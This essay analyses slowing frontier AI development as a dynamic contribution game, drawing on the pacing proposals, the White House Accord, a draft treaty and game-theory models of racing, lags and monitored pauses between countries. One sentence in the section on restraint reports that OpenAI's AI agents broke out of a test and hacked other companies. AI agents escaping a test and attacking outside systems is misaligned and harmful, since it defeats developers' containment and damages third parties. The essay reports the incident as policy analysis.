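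The conditions were also simple. In the experiments by Duffy, Baker and Halloran, Gallier, and Battaglini and their colleagues, groups had three to five members, all with the same endowment and the same returns from the project. Players therefore knew what finishing was worth to the others and had no reason to argue about who should pay more. They were also anonymous or unable to talk, so they couldn't agree on a timetable in advance. Unequal partners would find it harder to cooperate, but partners who can talk might find it easier to choose a timetable and recover from a slow start.

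## Does slowing AI development resemble paying into a joint project?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI systems can do AI research, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might need more time, but each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole field.

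Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the usual reading. In this reading, each developer would benefit from a safer pace but would rather leave the slowing down to the others, just as each of the two towns would rather have the other pay for the bridge. A developer contributes by holding back, as a country does when it limits its pollution.

Nobody appears to have analysed an AI slowdown as a dynamic contribution game. The closest work may be *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which uses evolutionary game theory to model AI researchers choosing whether to accept the burden of following a norm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rival developers who choose how fast to advance, but their review of related work includes no contribution games. The comparison below is therefore an untested analogy, and the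 theorems behind it assume payoffs that AI developers may not have.

### The proposals

The head of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a staged plan in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
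2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so, but he does not want them to stop training models. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

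Other companies have taken smaller steps. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September plan (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new name for AI). The Accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

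The Accord had no dates until the companies met the White House's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

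The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI far more capable than people. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²², and restrict some research. An appendix describes how to move slowly, in stages, from the present situation to the full agreement.

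A proposal from May 2026 would bypass companies and governments. Individual researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers across the frontier companies did the same. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company. Once the pledge took effect, researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

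### Restraint that helps a competitor

So far, the companies have mostly contributed to monitoring. None of the Accord's dated steps requires anyone to train models more slowly, and Amodei presents his first step mainly as a way to verify later restraint. OpenAI did pause some of its training in July, because its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. Altman said the incident forced the pause, so it was hardly a contribution to a joint project.

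Slower training would cost a developer revenue, some of which would go to its rivals. By contrast, when one of the towns paid for a stretch of track, the other gained the use of it but did not take the first town's customers.

The formula for the stepwise timetables can include this effect. Suppose two developers face the same figures as the towns with their tram line. The project needs restraint worth 100 million in total, each million of restraint returns 0.6 million to each developer in lower risk, and completion brings each another 4 million. Now let each million of restraint by one developer also shift m million of profit to the other. The most that a developer will contribute in the last round is then

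c* = b / (1 + m − λ),

and each step can be at most q times the next one, where

q = δ(λ + m) / (1 + m − λ).

If both hold back equally, the shifts cancel out, so finishing is still worth 14 million to each. But holding back alone is more expensive. With fully patient developers, the results are as follows:

| Profit shifted to the rival per million of restraint (millions) | Largest last step by each developer (millions) | q | Fewest rounds |
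|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.08 | 16 |

A larger shift also makes the threat to stop more severe, because a developer that defaults loses the business its rival was giving up, but this does not make up for the greater temptation to default. The developers can still finish, but they need more rounds, and every round has to go well.

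In the first row, restraint wins a company business. Amodei thinks this happens with some safety practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a race to the top, and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that running this race alongside the race to build AI is not worthwhile if even the best company's practices are far from adequate. The recruiting effect is plausible for evaluator access, which makes a company look careful, but seems less likely for slower training, which leaves the company with a weaker product.

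Developers also differ in what they would give up. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. If everyone slows equally, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei writes that developers can coordinate their pace without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company in third place may therefore refuse, or ask the leader to slow down more.

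### What counts as finished?

A slowdown could be complete in two different senses. Enough developers might have joined it, or they might have held back for long enough.

If the number of participants matters most, the completion jump could be very large. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A halt enforced worldwide could last for decades if necessary. If the safety problem takes ten years to solve, almost all of the benefit comes from the worldwide halt.

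Slowing AI development resembles the all-or-nothing bridge more than the tram line. If partial restraint is nearly worthless, threatening to abandon it puts little pressure on other countries. An agreement under which restraint begins only once enough countries have joined suits such a project better. Early stages can still help if they develop ways to check compliance, since no country would sign the full agreement without those.

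Amodei sees more value in partial success. He thinks even one or two extra years spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In that case, each extra month of delay has some benefit, and the logic of the tram line applies. The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is, which game theory cannot settle.

If the length of the slowdown matters most, nobody knows how long it would have to be to complete the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a particularly dangerous model, so they propose a cautious limit, below the computing power used to train some models that existed in 2025.

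Uncertainty of this kind can remove the benefit of a completion jump. Suppose a safety programme costs 100 million and is worth 90 million to each of two developers, but only if it succeeds. If they know the cost, they can each pay 50 million in a single round. If the cost is instead equally likely to be any amount from 50 to 150 million, each million after the first 50 raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth only 0.9 million to the developer that pays it. So neither pays anything in a single round, although success is worth 180 million to them together and the cost can't exceed 150 million.

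Paying in steps could help if the developers could see when the programme had succeeded. After spending 100 million without success, they would know that at most 50 million remained. The next million would then have a 2 per cent chance of completing the programme, with an expected value of 1.8 million to each developer, so either would be willing to continue alone. But no clear signal will show when AI has become safe enough. Developers might pass that point without noticing or declare success too early, and they have no known upper limit like the 150 million on what is needed.

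### What stays paid

In one respect, slowing AI development is more like paying rent than paying to build a bridge. If a town stops paying for a bridge, the money it has already put in stays there, but a developer that has trained slowly for a year can resume at full speed the next morning. That developer can't recover the revenue it gave up, and the others keep only the time they gained and whatever safety research they did with it.

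Parties can cooperate even when their restraint is reversible. In the missile example, two countries could cooperate fully at once even though either could take its missiles back out of storage. AI developers could likewise slow down together immediately, each ready to speed up if the other did. But capability in AI development can only go up, so a developer that cheats keeps what it gains, and irreversibility helps the defector.

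In the missile example, with a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 50 points per period, while a country that cheats gets 100 per period until its rival notices and nothing afterwards. Cheating is worse than keeping the agreement as long as the rival notices within three periods. If the cheater keeps an advantage worth 20 points per period after being noticed, the rival has to notice within two. If that advantage exceeds 37.5 points, cheating is better even when the rival notices after one period.

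Retaliation is also more dangerous for AI developers than it was for the towns. A town that stopped paying left the existing track unharmed, but a developer that retaliates by racing adds capabilities that neither side can remove, and it shares the resulting risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities that are ahead of safety research continue to cause risk even while both firms pause. A developer might therefore hesitate to carry out its threat, and its rival might count on that hesitation.

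Evaluator access comes closer to a sunk payment than slower training does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the arrangement is meant to last. Anthropic could presumably still end it, but the evaluators would keep what they had learned about its training methods, and everyone would see them leave. Similarly, under the draft treaty, once inspectors know where a country keeps its AI chips, the country can hide them again only by moving them. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks, and a country can't undo those.

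| Step | What the participant gives up | What remains if it changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Privacy, and some freedom to cut corners | The evaluators' knowledge, and a visible breach |
| The Accord's controls and audits | Money and staff time | Any findings and any controls the company keeps |
| Slower training | Revenue and market position | Safety research done in the meantime |
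| The draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Inspectors' knowledge of where the chips were |
| The researchers' walkout | Pay, and perhaps a job or a visa | A delay of weeks or months |

The steps that are easier to make permanent are mostly those that reduce the danger least. Evaluators and audits are useful mainly because they let people check the more demanding steps that might follow.

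### Who can see the payments

A town could threaten to stop contributing because it saw the total after every round. AI developers don't publish a comparable total. The public sees the models a company releases, but not the more capable ones it may be using internally. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a delay in seeing progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap if every company had them and rivals trusted their reports. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Accord goes less far, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. A rival may therefore learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. Stan notes that the December commitments include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

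The draft treaty relies mainly on controlling hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can trace through a small number of suppliers. The coalition would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Research on better algorithms is harder to monitor because it can take place on paper or in a few people's heads, and it makes smaller training runs more dangerous over time.

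The researchers' pledge has a different problem, which is that nobody could force them to leave work once the threshold was reached. The website would show the pledges, so people could see how close they were to the threshold, and waiting for it would protect them from acting alone. But they would give up nothing until then, and each would have a reason to break the promise afterward. If a thousand people had promised to walk out, one who stayed would keep their salary and hardly weaken the walkout.

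The walkout may also delay AI development less as AI takes over more of the work. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. A company whose researchers walked out could assign more AI agents to their projects, although the proposal assumes that companies still depend on their staff.

### Whether there is a last round

The Accord's dated steps end on 31 January 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, with a 120-day window to answer questions about AI policy. That window closes in mid-February. The companies have agreed to keep meeting about safety standards, and the Accord leaves room for later laws, so they probably expect further rounds, though they don't know what those rounds will require. If they thought nothing would follow, they would have little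 reason to do more than the minimum in January.

The technology itself could create a more serious last round. If one developer automates AI research and pulls far ahead, the others may have no later chance to respond. Nobody knows when this might happen, so the closest parallel is the tram game that ends at a random date. In that game, without a completion jump, each town could pay 26 per cent of what it still owed if the probability of another round was 0.9. The figure falls to 17 per cent at 0.8, 5 per cent at 0.7 and zero at two thirds.

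These figures assume a constant probability. If the developers knew a date after which it would stay below two thirds, cooperation would unravel from that date back to the present. Uncertainty about the date may prevent this, as may a real completion jump. Still, developers have more leverage over each other while they expect many more rounds, which is an argument for starting to cooperate before anyone is close to automating research.

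### Antitrust law

Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break the law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that courts could treat a joint pause in developing and releasing models the same way.

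A court might not accept safety as a defence. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

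The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, high if the companies sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for defectors, are also evidence of an agreement.

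Conditional pledges between companies therefore carry more legal risk than small steps that each company takes on its own. Anthropic came close to making such a pledge in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It didn't specify a threshold or who would decide whether the others had met it. If the companies met to settle those details, they would create the kind of agreement Felstead warns about. Small steps don't need a contract, because each company can watch the others and decide whether to continue. But companies that can't discuss a timetable may fail to settle on the same one, and may mistake another company's slow start for a refusal.

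The government could reduce this risk. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that federal agencies issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research rather than condemn it outright. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the chairman of one of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the White House task force. The chairman's role may reassure the companies, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases.

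Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by ordering every developer to stop at specified capability levels, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's proposed speed limits would work this way if they became law. For now, each developer can set its own pace and watch what the others do.

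## Can rival AI developers sustain a slowdown without an enforcer?

In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, two AI developers can hold each other to a safe pace without a contract or a regulator, but only if they see each other's progress soon enough and the danger is large compared with the profit from getting ahead. In many cases, though, racing at full speed is also an equilibrium. In static models, competitors choose only once how much safety to give up for speed, so they can't respond to each other's progress. Examples include the basic game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) and the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026).

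### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so it never falls. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes, so a hazard of 0.1 means a chance of just under 10 per cent per unit of time.

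A firm's profit rises at a proportional rate α per unit of its own capability and falls at a smaller proportional rate β per unit of its rival's. Development costs nothing, so fear of disaster is the only reason to slow down. The firms care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and the discount rate r is 3. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. The table shows how fast a firm's profit grows, minus the hazard it faces. The firms start level at the threshold, except in the top right cell, where that firm starts slightly ahead.

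| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm paces | 0.5 | 0, while it stays ahead |
| The firm races | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If both pace, for instance, each advances at speed 1/2, so profit grows at 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the hazard is zero. If both race, profit grows at 2 − 1 = 1, but the hazard takes away 0.9, leaving 0.1. These rates form a prisoners' dilemma. Over the whole future, pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 per unit of current profit, and racing together 1/(3 − 0.1), or about 0.345.

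A firm that slows down alone gives up α(1 − g) in growth, which is 1 here. If both slow down, each gives up only (α − β)(1 − g), or 0.5, because each also benefits from the other's slower progress. Slowing down removes a hazard of 0.9 in either case, so it is worthwhile if both firms do it but not if only one does.

The same two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
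|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; the firms cannot keep pacing together |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. If that value is R, the effective hazard is 1/R − (r − α + β). It equals the actual hazard when the actual hazard is constant, but differs when the danger grows as capabilities pull further ahead of safety.

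Below the lower cutoff, a firm that races gets at least the value of a mutual race, whatever its rival does. It faces the same danger as in a mutual race, because the danger depends only on the leading firm, and it earns at least as much. So no agreement worth less to a firm than a mutual race can stop it from racing. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the reduction in risk is worth more to it than the growth it loses.

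Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier in this model, and so does faster progress on safety. Safety research raises the speed at which the firms can develop safely, so they give up less by pacing. If g were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a hazard of 0.9 would be enough to rule out always racing. Patience helps only if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later.

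All three regions describe Markov-perfect equilibria, in which the firms respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold. Firms that also respond to past actions can use a version of the stop-for-good punishment, in which both race forever once either departs from the agreed path. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth more than mutual racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. The threat is credible because mutual racing is itself an equilibrium.

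### Leads and late starts

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to give up its lead by slowing down and waiting while the firm behind races to draw level. With the figures above, a leader at the safety threshold will do this only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29, the progress a firm makes in 0.29 units of time at full speed. A leader that is further ahead does better to keep its lead and accept the danger.

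Starting late can also rule out pacing. If two level firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the example, pausing is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Two racing firms cover that distance in about an eighth of a unit of time, after which both would rather keep racing.

In the model, neither firm can affect the rate of safety progress, g. This is a serious simplification, because companies that slow down could move researchers to safety work, which would raise g and favour pacing. A third firm would make a slowdown harder to sustain, because if it raced, the other two could no longer keep the leading capability at a safe level by pacing.

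### When one firm slows down first

Between the two cutoffs, both firms would prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm that is 0.1 ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. It paces for 0.2 units of time, until its rival draws level, and then both race. The firm gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up with 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

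If the rival began to pace once it drew level, the leader would instead get about 0.370. But in the racing equilibrium, the rival races whatever the firms' capabilities are, so it has no reason to treat the slowdown as an invitation to pace. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked AI companies to stop training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Lawfare attributes this to a similar problem, that no company could be confident the others would follow.

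*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) argues that one company should pause alone, on the understanding that it will resume training if the others don't join. In the meantime, its researchers would work on safety and products. The argument also applies to the failed slowdown, where the leader loses only about 1.5 per cent of its value if the rival keeps racing and gains about 7 per cent if the rival responds by pacing. A leader that is unsure how the rival will respond should therefore try slowing down if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will pace. The equilibrium analysis excludes this gamble because it assumes that each firm already knows the other's strategy.

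A firm that is level with its rival or behind it has less reason to slow down first. The rival would keep raising the leading capability on its own, so the firm would lose ground without becoming safer, even temporarily.

Irving also disputes that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than they would simply pause. A conditional promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies rarely do. A company that had paused alone would face the same difficulty in deciding whether its rivals had really followed.

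### How late can a rival notice?

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. To allow for AI models that companies use only internally, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capability is visible to the rival, earns profit and creates danger.

Suppose one firm secretly starts to race. Once its faster progress begins to show in its deployed models, it has a further L units of time in which the rival's deployed models still reflect pacing. After that, the rival's response shows up, and both race for good. The firm's net growth is 0.6 in the first period and 0.1 in the second, as in the table of growth rates. Its value from cheating, discounted at 3 and measured from the moment when the faster progress first shows, is

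B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9.

The first term covers the period before the rival responds, when the figure is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The second covers the race that follows, when it is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. Cheating is worth 0.345 if there is no lag, the same as a mutual race, but almost 0.417 if the lag is very long, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing.

The longest lag at which pacing survives, L*, makes the two equal, so B(L*) = P(0), where P(0) is the value of pacing together from the threshold. Here this means that

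e^(−2.4L*) = (1/2.4 − 0.4) / (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.232,

which gives an L* of about 0.61. If the lag is longer, a firm gains by cheating even though it knows that a permanent race will follow.

The permitted lag depends heavily on the hazard. The table keeps the other figures the same, so pacing together is always worth 0.40.

| Constant hazard | Value of racing together | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
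|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any lag |

At the upper cutoff, the reduction in danger from slowing down offsets the lost growth, so secrecy no longer makes racing attractive. But firms that start out even can still end up racing. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium for any lag and any hazard, because a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

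These lags have no fixed length in months. If one unit of time were a year, L* would be about seven months, but the firms would be discounting the future at 300 per cent a year. If a unit were ten years, L* would be about six years, and the profits of two racing firms would grow by only about 10 per cent a year. The model requires firms to discount the future faster than their profits grow in a mutual race, so it is awkward to apply to companies growing very quickly.

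Fudenberg and Koh do not compare their model with contribution games, but the lag in their model seems to play the same role as step size in those games. A town could withhold one instalment before the other noticed. Similarly, an AI developer can pull ahead only by the distance it can gain during the lag. With a lag of 0.61, it builds a lead of about 0.30 before its rival responds, and the rival never closes the gap because both then advance at full speed.

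Cutting a slowdown into smaller stages therefore does not help if the developers still see each other's progress late. To make pacing easier to sustain, they have to reveal their internal progress sooner, for example through embedded evaluators, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

### A pause between two countries

Governments may notice cheating too late even if they inspect each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The paper takes many of its figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and proposals for AI. Under the group's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

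In Gan's scenario, the leader has a six-month lead but could pause alone for 12 months before the follower caught up. Catching up takes that long because 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the leader does safety research during those 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27 per cent, but a mutual pause can last longer, and after 24 months the probability is 7 per cent.

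These reductions depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the final stage of AI development also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country's development continues and remains dangerous, the probability of catastrophe is 94 per cent after the leader pauses alone and 79 per cent after both countries pause for 24 months.

Gan assigns each country four possible payoffs under the agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly breaks out while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts its research and both get 1.

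The response window is the time available to discover a breakout and react to it. If the follower breaks out, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example, and simply assumes a 12-month window for a breakout by the leader.

A follower that cheats gains 0.7 if it escapes discovery (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. It will therefore comply if the inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they miss a breakout throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). Deterring a breakout therefore requires

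m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27m, whether or not anyone cheats. Since a country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. At that rate, inspectors deter the follower only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

### Why the agreement runs out

The window starts at 12 months but shrinks during the pause, even if neither country advances, because both keep installing computing power. In the example, this doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress, so a secret programme that starts a year later advances twice as fast at the same level of capability. Copying doesn't speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by less than half over that year.

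| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating, so both would prefer to race. Anyone watching only the capability gap would miss this change, because the gap stays the same throughout.

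The countries could extend the agreement to month 25.5 if the follower also committed to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verified it. In the simulations, this cuts the risk that remains during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. The payoff from cooperating then rises from about 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country is willing to spend more on monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then long enough.

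Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and by then so little of it remains that the leader will restart on schedule before the follower can catch up. Growing computing power therefore never ends the agreement in this case. The game simply stops applying. Other changes to the example can shorten the agreement or prevent it:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the countries would still cooperate |
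|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The window for a breakout by the leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | They never start |

In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research instead of copying. At half the monitoring cost, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, so the two countries could start an agreement after all. Cheaper monitoring therefore matters most between closely matched countries.

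In this model, a later breakout is faster only because stocks of AI chips grow, so freezing both countries' stocks would keep breakouts from getting faster. In reality, better algorithms could still speed them up. Gan suggests scheduling the restart earlier, or requiring inspectors to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on.

The leader could also offer the follower something in return for holding back. In an earlier model, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that a follower may agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when technological dominance is very valuable, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is in the right range.

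### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. They depend on the value a country places on surviving and the extra value it places on controlling advanced AI, and Gan says no evidence guides either number. The dates help show which changes lengthen or shorten an agreement, but they don't predict how long a real one would last.

Deterrence in this model also offers limited protection against a country that cheats anyway. At the minimum monitoring rate, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make about 0.19 discoveries per month, roughly three and a half times the highest rate the countries would pay for. A government that wanted protection from a reckless or mistaken rival would find this hard to accept.

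Being overtaken during the pause may also be less harmful than the payoffs imply. In the simulation, a follower that breaks the pause on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. If only arriving first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating. The payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it against its rival.

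Gan's payoffs also form a prisoners' dilemma, but some writers dispute that the AI race is one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts the description for nuclear arms races but not for AI. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that a country that lost control of a superintelligent system would suffer along with its rival. If that loss were bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, countries would stop out of self-interest, though they might still fail to trust or verify each other. The essay concedes that current investment suggests the major powers do not yet see the danger that way.

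In Gan's example, a breakout by one country carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, that risk would only have to reach 34 per cent for breaking out to be no better for a country than cooperating. The countries could then keep the pause without monitoring, though mutual racing would still be an equilibrium.

A more dangerous mutual race can make a pause harder to sustain. The risk from such a race is 40 per cent in the example. If it were above about 53 per cent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so the rival would have no reason to fear being caught. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger always favours pacing, partly because a firm in the lead can make itself safer by slowing down. A country that has already paused can't further reduce the danger from its rival.

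This problem arises when Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulated scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk. At first, no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the leader would not respond to it. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The countries can then cooperate until month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where the race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts a little over five months.
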